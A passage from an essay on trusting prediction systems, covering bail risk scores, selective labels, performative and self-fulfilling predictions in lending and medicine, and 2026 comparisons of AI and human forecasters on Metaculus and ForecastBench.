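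The physical models are also opaque by Humphreys's definition, since no forecaster can follow every calculation in one. But forecasters expect the equations in a physical model to hold in any storm, which gives them some reason to trust it in conditions nobody has seen before. They have less reason to trust a learned model in those conditions, so they have to rely more on its record, and its record in live forecasting covers only two seasons.

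Each new storm tests the hurricane model again, whereas Wu and Zhang tested their face classifier on a fixed collection of photos. Forecasters also trust the model's tracks more than its wind speeds, as they would trust any instrument more in the part of its range where it is accurate.

Unlike the official forecasters, most people in a storm's path have never looked at the model's errors. They don't need to, because the forecasters do this for them.

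### Knowing, repeating and giving reasons

Calling a system an instrument rather than an authority makes little difference to whether its users have knowledge. According to process reliabilism, a true belief produced by a reliable process can be knowledge even if the believer can't show that the process is reliable. If a well-tested model correctly predicts that a storm will turn north, a forecaster who believed the prediction and understood the model's limits may well have known that the storm would turn north.

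When a system gives a probability, whether the user gains knowledge depends on which claim she believes. A loan officer who sees a 12% risk of default and concludes that the applicant will repay is probably right, but she doesn't know it. At most she knows that about 12% of applicants with that score default, and only if the software is well calibrated.

Whether we call a prediction system an instrument or an authority matters more when a user passes its prediction on to someone else. Philosophers have usually held that only people can testify. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, discuss a looser notion, "quasi-testimony", which allows that devices can do something like testifying under some conditions. Sparrow and Flenady, drawing on the philosopher Robert Brandom, argue more strictly that to assert something is to take responsibility for defending it. In their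 view, machines can't assert anything because they can't be responsible for anything, and their outputs give nobody a reason to believe or act until a person vouches for them.

Brandom describes a parrot that reliably squawks "That is red" at red things. You can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, but the parrot hasn't made a claim it could defend. This example makes Sparrow and Flenady's conclusion look too strong, because the squawk is evidence whether or not anyone vouches for the parrot. They can reply that whoever draws the inference takes responsibility for trusting the parrot. That seems right, and it means an accurate output can be evidence even without an accountable speaker.

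A user may therefore repeat an output, but she should be careful how she words it. If the officer tells her manager that the software gives a 12% risk, she is responsible only for reporting the figure correctly, whereas if she asserts that the risk is 12%, she is responsible for the figure too. Sparrow and Flenady point out that "the machine said so" would then be an excuse and not a justification. To justify the figure, she would have to give reasons for relying on the software, such as its record on similar applicants and who tested it.

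She doesn't have to explain how it works. Sparrow and Flenady accept that it may be enough for someone with a record of sound judgement to have watched a machine over time and found it reliable. This will often satisfy the manager, who wants to know whether to use the figure. The applicant is more likely to ask why the software gave her a 12% risk, and she can't learn that from its record with other people. This doesn't settle whether the law entitles her to an answer.

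Some uses of a prediction need reasons beyond the system's reliability. Sparrow and Flenady give the example of a police force that uses a system's outputs to justify arresting members of a minority the force has long over-policed. Even if an expert truthfully reported that the system was reliable, residents could still ask whether the police should use it at all, and the answer would depend partly on the history and purpose of policing.

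## The view that some judgements about people should not be handed to prediction

Some critics argue that certain judgements about people should not rest on a prediction system, however good its record. Someone who objects to the police acting on a reliable system, for example, need not dispute its accuracy. These critics can accept everything preemptionists say about what to believe, because their claim is about what a court, hospital or employer may do with the belief.

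Bail is the standard example. After an arrest in the United States, a judge often decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. No court has convicted the defendant yet, so the decision depends largely on a forecast of whether he will miss his trial or commit a crime if released. Many courts give the judge a risk score based on the records of earlier defendants.

### Being judged by other people's records

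In *The Death of the Legal Subject* (2022), the legal scholar Katrina Geddes argues that scores predicting reoffending displace knowledge of a defendant's intentions, motives and moral capacities. A defendant may have a good reason to stay out of trouble, such as a new baby, but his score depends on the features he shares with people who reoffended. Geddes thinks this conflicts with the basis of criminal law, which justifies punishment by treating people as able to choose what they do.

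She gives the example of a concert where 99% of the audience got in without paying. You bought a ticket, but a prosecutor charges you anyway because, statistically, you probably didn't. If a court convicted you on that evidence, your decision to pay would have made no difference to what happened to you.

Courts also distinguish between kinds of evidence that are equally strong. Suppose a ride-sharing car injures a pedestrian, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says it was an Uber. Now suppose there is no witness, but 80% of the ride-sharing cars in the area are Ubers. People tend to think only the witness's evidence could justify making Uber pay. One reason is that if market share were enough, Uber would also pay for accidents caused by its competitors, and those competitors would have less reason to drive carefully.

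These examples concern past acts, and Geddes accepts that predicting a future act is a different task. But she thinks the same objection applies, and that jailing someone on a prediction adds a further wrong because it takes away their chance to prove the prediction false. A score is also hard to challenge when even the court can't explain it, as in the Loomis case in Wisconsin.

One reply is that judges generalise too. A judge who releases a defendant because he has a steady job relies on a belief about how people with steady jobs behave. Every defendant can also claim to have good intentions, so hearing this may not improve the judge's forecast. Geddes's best answer is that a hearing has purposes other than accuracy. The defendant can correct mistakes and explain himself, and the court treats him as a responsible person by listening. This is a good argument for giving him a hearing, but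 it doesn't show that the judge should ignore the score, and Geddes herself doesn't call for a ban.

### Projecting the past onto people who can change

Rona-Tas objects more generally that prediction systems find patterns in past data and rely on those patterns continuing. He points out that software can recognise a Ford Escort in a photograph but can't predict what the car will look like in ten years. A credit model learns how borrowers' older records predicted their more recent ones, and the bank assumes that today's records will predict the future in the same way.

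Prediction assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is riskier with people because they can change on purpose. Rona-Tas sees a paradox in predictive policing, which treats some people as bound to commit crimes and then blames them for choosing to. Someone with a 60% risk of reoffending can still be free to choose, so this objection is too strong when applied to probabilities. It has more force against officials who treat a high score as a fact about someone's character.

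A rule can also leave no room for change. When the pandemic stopped school exams in Britain, an algorithm predicted pupils' grades. According to Geddes, a strong pupil at a school with poor past results could not get a higher grade than earlier pupils there had achieved.

Geddes considers the objection that people's imaginations can be just as narrow. A wealthy judge, for example, may be unable to picture a poor neighbourhood improving. She answers that people can at least recognise a break with the past, while an algorithm can't go beyond its data. But this doesn't mean that judges do so reliably, and evidence can settle whether they do.

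Rona-Tas also notes that banks use scores for credit cards and small loans, but a committee discusses a company's request for millions. If algorithms were simply better, he argues, banks would use them where they have the most to lose. Part of the reason is that a committee costs too much for a small loan. He thinks power also plays a part, because a large company can bargain with the bank, whereas a consumer has to bear the consequences of the bank's rough guesses.

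### A prediction is not yet a decision

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) argues against what it calls "predictive optimization" systems, which use machine learning to predict an individual's future and make decisions about that person based on the prediction. A central part of its argument is that even a perfect prediction doesn't determine what should be done about it. The researchers collected 47 examples of these systems from 387 reports, articles and web pages, and studied eight of the examples closely.

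| System | Decision | What the decision-maker cares about | What the system predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Whether to release a defendant, or the bail amount | Risk before trial | Re-arrest within two years, or missing court |
| Allegheny Family Screening Tool | Whether to investigate a family | Child maltreatment | Foster care, or several referrals, within two years |
| HireVue | Whether to interview or hire someone | Job performance | Success after joining the firm |
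| Navigate | Whether to offer a student help | Dropping out | Varies, for example enrolment next autumn |
| Upstart | Whether to lend, and at what rate | Creditworthiness | Repayment or future salary |
| Facebook's suicide prediction | Whether to request a welfare check | Suicide risk | Whether someone would assess the risk as high |
| ImpactPro | Whether to offer a patient extra care | Medical risk | Healthcare costs |
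| Velogica | Whether to offer life insurance | Insurance risk | Death, or the customer letting the policy lapse |

What a system predicts often differs from what its users need to know. ImpactPro predicts how much a patient will cost, so it can underestimate the needs of people who have trouble getting care, because they cost less than equally sick people who get it easily. Wang and colleagues count this mismatch among seven flaws that they say recur in these systems and are hard to fix through better engineering.

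1. **A good prediction may not lead to a good decision.** Two students may be equally likely to drop out, one because she is failing and the other because she is moving to another city. Extra tuition would help only the first.
2. **The system predicts a substitute for what matters.** COMPAS predicts arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes.
3. **The training data don't match the place of use.** Some courts use a tool called the Public Safety Assessment in areas where violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in its training data. The tool then overstates the risk, and judges jail too many people.
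4. **Individual lives are hard to predict.** Epic, a healthcare technology company, said that its tool for predicting sepsis scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. A later study in hospitals measured 0.63.
5. **Errors fall unevenly on different groups.** If people in one group reoffend more often than people in another, a calibrated system can't give both groups the same rate of false alarms.
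6. **Appeals are expensive.** A Dutch algorithm wrongly accused about 30,000 parents of welfare fraud, many of them because of incorrect data, and they had no way to contest it. Proper appeals need staff, which reduces the savings from automation.
7. **People respond to the rule.** One proposed formula for allocating kidneys favoured patients who would live longest after a transplant. Younger patients would have had a better chance of a kidney, so the formula gave people with kidney disease a reason not to delay the failure of their own.

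Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are illegitimate by default and that developers should have to show how they avoid these flaws. At present, critics usually have to prove that a system does harm.

Several of the flaws affect people as well. A judge relies on arrest records and can't foresee a crime committed on impulse. These flaws therefore count against a system only if it is worse than whatever it would replace. The first flaw is different, because it would remain even if the predictions were perfect.

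In earlier work, the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and several economists argued that many policy decisions need only a prediction. Their example was taking an umbrella, which doesn't affect whether it rains. Wang and colleagues reply that they found no real case like this among the systems they studied. Evacuating a town before a hurricane comes close, since it doesn't move the storm. Bail is different because the bail amount and time in jail can both change what the defendant does later. Someone who might miss court might also need only help getting there.

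Narayanan, who co-wrote that paper, later argued in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (2025) that the debate about such systems had concentrated too much on bias. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS gave false alarms for Black defendants nearly twice as often as for white ones. Narayanan asks whether COMPAS would have been just if ProPublica had found no disparity. Jailing people for crimes they might commit would still be what some scholars call "precrime". He doesn't say that this is always wrong, but he thinks a test for bias can't settle whether it is.

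He also argues that software needs explicit goals, while officials often discover their priorities only by choosing between actual policies. Programmers may then end up writing the goals, though they have no authority to do so. He says that algorithms for allocating transplant organs came to favour saving the most lives or years of life over other principles, with little public debate.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

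Acting on a prediction can also hide the outcome that would test it. If a judge jails a defendant before trial, no one learns whether he would have come to court. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because outcomes, or "labels", exist only for the people a decision-maker selected. Banks have the same problem with the loan applicants they refuse.

Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants and jail the other 300. Of those released, 105 (15%) miss their trials. If the judges had released everyone, the rate could have been anywhere from 10.5%, if none of the other 300 had missed their trials, to 40.5%, if all of them had, and the records alone can't narrow this range.

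A judge may have jailed a defendant for a reason that nobody recorded, such as a threat the defendant made in the courtroom. A researcher who assumed that this defendant would have behaved like released ones with the same age, charge and criminal record would underestimate how dangerous he was, and an algorithm that recommended releasing him would seem safer than it is. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that ignoring such information makes both the predictions and the tests of them misleading.

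Human judges have this problem too, because they learn about only one of their two kinds of mistake. They hear about released defendants who commit crimes, but never learn which jailed defendants would have done nothing wrong.

### Predictions that change what they predict

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank that thinks a borrower is risky may charge him more interest, which makes him more likely to default.

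Developers usually choose a model by minimising its average error on a fixed set of data. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with the performative risk:

PR(*θ*) = E[ℓ(*Z*; *θ*)], where *Z* is drawn from D(*θ*)

Here *θ* stands for the model's settings, *Z* for a case with its outcome, ℓ for the penalty for error (such as the squared difference used in the Brier score), and E for the average. D(*θ*) is the population of cases that results when people act on the model with those settings. Both the penalty and D(*θ*) depend on *θ*, so changing the model also changes the data used to judge it.

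A model is at a stable point if it does at least as well as any other model on the data its use produces. Retraining it on those data would give the same model.

Suppose a bank sets interest rates according to predicted risk, and the share of borrowers who default is 5% plus half the predicted risk. At first the bank treats everyone as risk-free, and 5% default. A model trained on these borrowers predicts a 5% risk, so the bank raises its rates, and 7.5% default. After retraining, the model predicts 7.5%, and 8.75% default. With further retraining, the prediction and the default rate both approach 10%, where they would be equal.

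At 10% the model is perfectly calibrated, but half the defaults happen only because the bank predicted them. An auditor who looked only at the bank's recent records would find nothing wrong. A later review, also called *Performative Prediction* (2023), compares stable points to echo chambers, because the data never give a reason to change the model.

The stable model isn't the most accurate one available. Its Brier score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A model that predicted no risk for anyone would keep interest rates low, so only 5% would default and it would score 0.05. Perdomo and colleagues prove that under certain conditions, including that borrowers don't react too strongly to the model, retraining leads to a stable point close to the most accurate model. Without those conditions, retraining may never reach a stable point.

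Choosing the model with the lowest performative risk doesn't solve the problem either. If a bank could set interest rates so high that everyone defaulted, it could predict a 100% chance of default for every borrower and have a performative risk of zero. *Prediction performativity and potential outcomes* argues more generally that building the effects of predictions into a model to make it more accurate often has undesirable results.

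Acting on a prediction can also prevent the predicted event. Chicago's police had a list of more than 400 people whom an algorithm rated as most likely to be involved in gun violence, as offenders or victims. Rona-Tas notes that if the list had been accurate and the police had used it to prevent shootings, the predictions would have turned out false. But the list predicted poorly, and gun violence rose after its introduction.

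A forecasting agent can have the same kind of effect. If campaigners for a treaty read that it has a 1% chance and give up, the chance may fall further.

### How a harmful model can look accurate

The most serious cases are in medicine. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 90% chance of dying, because its training data come from a time when few such patients got treatment. With treatment, 40 would survive. The hospital judges treatment futile for anyone at such high risk and withdraws it, and 95 die.

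The model now looks good. It predicted 90 deaths, 95 patients died, and its Brier score is 0.05. If the hospital had treated everyone, 60 would have died and the score would have been 0.33. Withdrawing treatment caused 35 more deaths and made the model look much more accurate. Doctors also can't tell which of the 95 they could have saved.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes how this could happen with a machine that does the work of a patient's lungs. If a hospital denies the machine to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, it may never notice that the technology has improved enough to help them.

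Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, work out when the harm caused by using a prediction model goes unnoticed. In their main example, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying cancer patients because of its side effects. It reserves the treatment for patients whom a model predicts will live longest, based on how fast their tumours grow. Fast-growing tumours kill sooner, but they also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who would have benefited. Those patients die even sooner, and the model becomes better at distinguishing patients who die sooner from those who live longer.

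They measure this ability with the AUC, on which Wu and Zhang's face classifier scored 0.954. In their simplified setting, a hospital that used to treat everyone or no one now decides whom to treat by a single yes-or-no feature. A rise in the AUC can then be either a good or a bad sign.

| Who gets treatment now | Who got it before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
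| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| High-risk patients | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| High-risk patients | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The last row shows perhaps the most familiar case. If doctors start giving an effective drug to people at high risk of a heart attack, fewer of them have heart attacks, and the model seems to become less accurate. A hospital that withdrew the model for this reason would give up something that saves lives.

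They also prove that a model which is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it is useless for deciding on treatment, because either the model changed nobody's treatment or it changed treatment only for people whom the treatment doesn't affect. A long record of good calibration is therefore much better evidence for a hurricane model than for one that guides treatment.

To deal with self-fulfilling prophecies, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that gives the model to randomly chosen doctors and compares how their patients do with how other doctors' patients do. The problem is therefore a reason to test decisions as well as predictions, not to give up prediction in medicine. Such a trial would be harder to run in courts, though randomising which judges see a score would raise fewer objections than randomising who goes to jail.

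People can also change their behaviour when they learn what has been predicted about them. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Bauer and Gill, 2023) reports an experiment in which participants saw scores that supposedly predicted their behaviour but were fundamentally wrong. The participants then behaved more as their scores predicted. Bauer and Gill think people may treat a score as a reference point for what others expect, and as an excuse to behave worse. When the person using the score had chosen to override it, algorithms' scores had this effect but human experts' scores did not.

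This complicates the argument that institutions should tell people their scores. A new employee who learns that software rated her a poor worker can challenge a mistaken rating, which she couldn't do if it were kept secret, but she may also start to work less hard. One experiment doesn't show how long that effect would last in a real job.

### The reply that judges predict too, and do it worse

A judge who doesn't use a prediction system still has to predict. If her predictions are worse than the system's, banning it will lead her to jail more harmless people or release more dangerous ones. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) provides the best-known evidence.

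"Human Decisions and Machine Predictions" uses records of about 750,000 New York City defendants from 2008 to 2013, and an algorithm trained on how the released defendants behaved. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that a defendant would not return to court, so "crime" in the paper's main results means failing to appear.

To deal with selective labels, the researchers used the fact that some judges release more people than others, while courts assign cases to judges almost at random. Lenient and strict judges therefore see similar defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 90 out of every 100 defendants and 18 of those miss court, while stricter judges release 80 and 15 of those miss court. The algorithm starts with the 90 released by the lenient judges and hypothetically jails the ten with the highest predicted risk. If seven of those ten actually missed court, only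 11 of the remaining 80 did, which is four fewer than under the stricter judges at the same release rate.

The method, called contraction, works because the algorithm chooses only among people whose behaviour is known. Contraction can't test what would happen if a court released defendants whom even lenient judges had jailed.

The study's main figures come from simulations in which some jailed defendants are released, so they also depend on assumptions about how those people would have behaved. In these simulations, using the algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the number of people jailed, or reduce the number jailed by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Kleinberg and colleagues found that such gains were possible while also reducing racial disparities, and they found similar results in a national dataset.

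They also trained an algorithm to predict what judges would decide. The results suggested that a key problem is that judges treat "noise" as signal, letting factors that are only weakly related to risk affect their decisions. This is a problem for Geddes, because some of what a judge learns from seeing and hearing a defendant may be misleading.

Other evidence on human prediction is more mixed. One experiment found that members of the public predicted reoffending about as well as COMPAS. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* and got nearly the same result, but algorithms beat people on three other datasets. The gap was especially large when people didn't immediately learn whether each prediction was right, and most judges don't get immediate feedback either.

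The strongest reply to the objection from respect is that using the algorithm could reduce jailing. If a city jails 10,000 defendants a year and could safely jail 4,190 fewer by using the algorithm, someone who rejects it out of respect for defendants has to explain why those people should be jailed.

### What the bail study leaves open

An objector can answer that the other 5,810 would still be in jail because of a forecast. The study compares two ways of choosing whom to detain, but doesn't address whether the state may detain people because of a forecast at all. If it may not, a more accurate method makes the practice less harmful but still unjust.

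Kleinberg and colleagues also leave it to judges and society to decide how high a risk justifies jail, and argue that the algorithm would help whatever threshold they choose. Narayanan contrasts this with a survey by the legal scholars Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson, who asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various periods in jail. People disliked jail so much that Stevenson and Mayson reckoned only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify even a short stay. They concluded that no existing tool can identify anyone who poses such a risk.

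If this argument is right, courts should release nearly everyone, and ranking defendants more accurately matters much less. But the argument rests on weighing the harms of detention against its benefits, so it would justify detention if a tool could identify people who were dangerous enough. Someone who objects to precrime in principle would still reject detention in that case.

Estimates of how much an algorithm could improve on judges are also uncertain. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) considers the case in which judges see information that the records lack. Without further assumptions, the data then give only a range for the possible improvement.

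### What happened when courts used risk scores

The simulations assume that the algorithm's choices take effect, but in practice judges usually receive a score or recommendation and can ignore it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, which supports Kleinberg's position.

Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 50% in borderline cases. Albright attributes this to judges being able to point to the recommendation if someone they release commits a violent crime. The recommendation therefore changed decisions partly by changing who would take the blame, as well as by informing judges about the risk.

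When Kentucky introduced risk scores, white defendants benefited more than Black defendants. According to research that Narayanan quotes, this was because judges in mostly white rural counties became more lenient in response to the scores than judges in racially mixed urban areas did, not because the scores were more biased than the judges. Testing the algorithm alone would have missed this difference between judges, which supports Narayanan's view that people should evaluate the whole institution.

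Geddes reports a study by Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac of the judges who responded most to risk scores when sentencing. Among these judges, Black defendants became four percentage points more likely to be jailed relative to white defendants, and their sentences became about 17% longer. The judges were more willing to be lenient towards high-scoring white defendants than towards high-scoring Black defendants.

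A court could try to keep the gains and meet Geddes's objection by using scores only in a defendant's favour. A low score would lead to release. Anyone else would get a hearing before a judge who hadn't seen the score, so that nobody went to jail because of other people's records. But the judge would know that none of the defendants before her had received a low score, and she might treat that as evidence against them.

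## How good the record is, and how anyone can tell

All four positions depend partly on how accurate prediction systems are. Preemptionists defer only to a source with a clearly better record than their own, and people who treat a system as an instrument need it to be reliable. Even someone who wants to keep predictions out of bail hearings has to ask how many more mistakes judges would make without them.

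Prediction systems' track records in courts and hospitals are hard to interpret, because acting on a prediction can hide the outcome or change it. Forecasts of elections, wars and prices seldom have that effect, and people and AI systems can answer the same questions before the outcomes are known. In three such tests in 2026, the leading AI systems scored close to strong human forecasters.

### Bots against professionals

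The forecasting website Metaculus has run tournaments for AI forecasters, which it calls bots, since 2024. In its spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots answered 297 questions about events up to May, such as how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid their answers from the bots. It then compared the professionals, as a team, with a team of ten bots. It chose the bots that had done best on the other 198 questions, so that luck on the shared questions couldn't get a bot onto the team. For yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

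The score depends on how much probability each team gave to what actually happened. For a yes-or-no question, the bot team's score is

100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

A score of zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals did better. If the professionals gave 70% to something that happened and the bots gave it 57%, the bots would score about −20, which was roughly their average in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026 they averaged −1.25, as if they had given 69% where the professionals gave 70%.

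The newest results came out on 1 December 2026. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the gap had shrunk to −0.26.

| Tournament | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
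| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The summer interval is estimated from Wilson's p-value of 0.935, the probability of a gap at least this large if the two teams were equally good.

The professionals still did better as individuals. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. These rankings use total points, so a bot gets no points for questions it doesn't answer. One of Preseen's bots answered only 71 of the 99 shared questions in spring, but its average score was higher than that of six of the professionals. Metaculus considers the team comparison more rigorous, because ranking more individuals makes it more likely that luck will put one of them in the wrong place.

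Most bots are much worse than the best ones. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. Metaculus reports that the best bot using its standard prompt finished 18th in spring. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot for a probability therefore can't assume that it forecasts as well as a specialised agent, although Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts ordinary models only about six months behind.

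### ForecastBench and its human baseline

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, has tested more than 500 entries. Each round has 500 yes-or-no questions. Half come from prediction markets and forecasting websites, and a program generates the rest from data such as share prices and economic statistics. When Karger, Bastani and colleagues introduced the benchmark, expert forecasters were clearly ahead of the best language model (p < 0.001).

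In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi AI's system had a p-value of 0.41, and those from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. In early results, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters on the data questions alone. The Institute considers the market questions a better test of human-like skill, because looking up many figures improves results on many of the data questions. Cassi's system had just become the first named AI entry to rank above the superforecasters on the market questions as well.

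The superforecasters answered different questions. Thirty-nine of them made one set of forecasts in July 2024, and the Institute has compared AI systems with those forecasts ever since, adjusting for how hard each question was. For a market question, it subtracts the squared error of the market's price on the day the forecasts were due. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 on 57 market questions, where the market scored 0.1003, so their adjusted score is −0.0173. Cassi's is slightly better, at −0.0220.

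Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, objects that the superforecasters in this comparison stopped forecasting two years ago. Its paper *Not So Fast* adds that they worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally discuss a question and keep revising their answers. The Institute admits that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it has announced a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

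The Metaculus results best answer the complaint about the old baseline, because professionals and bots there forecast the same questions in the same season. Good Judgment itself praised Metaculus in July for keeping its human benchmarks up to date, and noted that the professionals had won every tournament by a large margin, but Metaculus had not yet published the two near-draws of 2026. The complaint about teamwork is harder to answer, because Metaculus made its professional team by combining individual forecasts, and a group that debated each question might have done better.

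Some readers think the comparison is instead unfair to the AI systems. One commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* that the benchmark compares a single model with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than any one member. This is a fair objection for a single model, but Cassi's system already combines several models.

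### Being handed the market price

For each market question, ForecastBench gives participants the market's price on the day the question set was built, ten days before forecasts are due. A system could do quite well by repeating that price. Good Judgment points out that the forecasts of one model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given.

In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's published data, Dominus (2026) calculates the score a forecaster would get by always copying the price. The score is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), after the adjustment for difficulty, so always forecasting 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100.

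| Forecasts on market questions | Score |
|---|---|
| 50% every time | 50 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| The price itself, copied | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi's system | 76.6 |

Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the price they had been given. None did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. About 90 entries were not clearly worse, and chance alone would make about two of them seem to beat the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters were the only two that seemed to beat it.

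Dominus thinks it is fair to judge those two without the correction, because other people had singled them out beforehand. Without it, both beat the price, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. This argument is sound for the superforecasters but weaker for Cassi, which the Institute had named because it was already at the top of the same leaderboard. But the superforecasters saw the price too, so copying the price can't explain how Cassi's system caught up with them.

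Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. An AI system did about as well as the market but, according to its own output, had relied heavily on market prices. Superforecasters did better before the September 2025 cut, because they gave it a 100% chance while the market was in the low 90s. This is weak evidence of better judgement, because they gained little compared with what they risked. Against a market at 92%, their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.0064 (0.08²) lower. If the cut hadn't come, they would have scored 1 and the market 0.8464, a difference of 0.1536, which is 24 times the gain.

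Whether a system had the market price matters most to people whose questions have no market. Without the price, ForecastBench's own models did little better than guessing. They couldn't search for news, so a forecasting agent that can should do better. But a score achieved with the price is weak evidence of how well a system would forecast the closure of a local factory.

### Luck

On 5 September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. Hundreds of people and bots competed to forecast events such as the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. In July, Metaculus users had given a bot a 15% chance of winning. The Hindustan Times reports that the winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent under 150 hours and about $2,000 on it, and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

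The Cup has only about 50 questions a season, so luck matters a lot. When Astral Codex Ten checked the summer standings in July, only two of the ten leading humans from spring were in the top ten again, and one of Preseen's bots had fallen from the top ten to around 40th. The human entrants also may not be the world's best. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, compares such wins to results in exhibition matches, even though he works with Preseen and has an incentive to present them as more significant. A year earlier, he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters, but he now thinks they are close.

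The scoring may also favour bots because it rewards prompt updating. Forecasters earn more points for being close to the truth for longer, and a bot can check the news every hour. Prompt updating is useful to anyone who wants current forecasts, but it doesn't show that the bot reasons better than a person does about the same news.

ForecastBench reduces the effect of luck by using more questions, but its developers also test many systems. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one superforecaster remarks that with new AI systems being tested every two weeks, one will eventually beat the human score by chance. Metaculus avoids this problem in its team comparison by choosing the bots on one set of questions and testing them on another.

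### No clear winner is not the same as a tie

A test can fail to find a difference between two forecasters because there is none, or because the test is too small to detect one. If each answered only five questions, almost any two forecasters would be statistically indistinguishable. Metaculus warns its readers not to interpret the spring result as a tie.

To show that two teams are about equal, you have to decide how large a gap you would ignore and then show that the real gap is smaller. Suppose you would ignore a gap of up to 5 points, which is like the difference between giving 70% to something that happened and giving it 67%. The whole spring interval, from −4.87 to 2.37, is within 5 points of zero, so the spring tournament is good evidence that the teams were about equal by that standard. The summer score was closer to zero, but its interval extends beyond 5 points in both directions,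 so it is weaker evidence of equality. If you care about gaps of 2 points, neither tournament shows whether the teams were about equal. If the professionals' true lead were 1.25 points, Metaculus would need more than 800 questions like those of spring for the interval to exclude zero.

Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* gives a rough scale on which the average person scores 0, the best AI forecasters 30 and professional superforecasters 35. The first premise of the track-record argument, that the system is right more often than you are, is therefore true for nearly everyone who asks a leading AI forecaster about the kinds of events in forecasting tournaments.

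### What the records leave out

Almost all the evidence comes from questions whose answers were known within months. The Cup covers four months, but many organisations need forecasts several years ahead. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at Mantic, thinks people are still better than AI at these longer forecasts, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough to check. A developer can test an agent on past events by giving it only information from before they happened, as long as its language model hasn't learned the outcomes from its training data.

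ForecastBench also has only yes-or-no questions. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*, most of the company's clients want something else, such as a probability for each of several outcomes or for a range of values. Metaculus does test these. In spring, the bots did slightly better than the professionals on 21 numerical questions but worse on 9 questions with several possible outcomes, though these are too few to show much.

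Rare events cause a different problem, because even a long record is weak evidence of whether an agent gets small probabilities right. About half of ForecastBench's market questions involve such probabilities, with prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Suppose an agent gives a 1% chance to each of 100 unrelated events whose true chance is 3%. There is about a 19% chance that at most one of them will happen, which would make the agent look well calibrated. On average, the mistake adds only (0.03 − 0.01)² = 0.0004 to its Brier score, too little to affect most rankings, but an insurer that relied on the agent would charge a third of what it should.

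Some useful forecasts can never be scored. If someone forecasts whether a new tariff would raise inflation, and the government never introduces the tariff, nobody can check the forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional questions like this about a year ago and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Astral Codex Ten reports that the institute's experts expect gradual improvement but still rate the systems below superforecasters on such questions.

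Even when the condition comes true, the outcome doesn't show what caused it. A party may win an election because the economy is already bad, and the economy may then stay bad whoever governs. Voters want to know what difference the party would make, but nobody can rerun the election to find out. The Institute is therefore testing AI forecasters on Freeciv, a strategy game that researchers can replay from a saved position with one thing changed. This should show whether the systems can tell causes from coincidences in the game, though real economies are harder to predict.

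### Outside the range of past data

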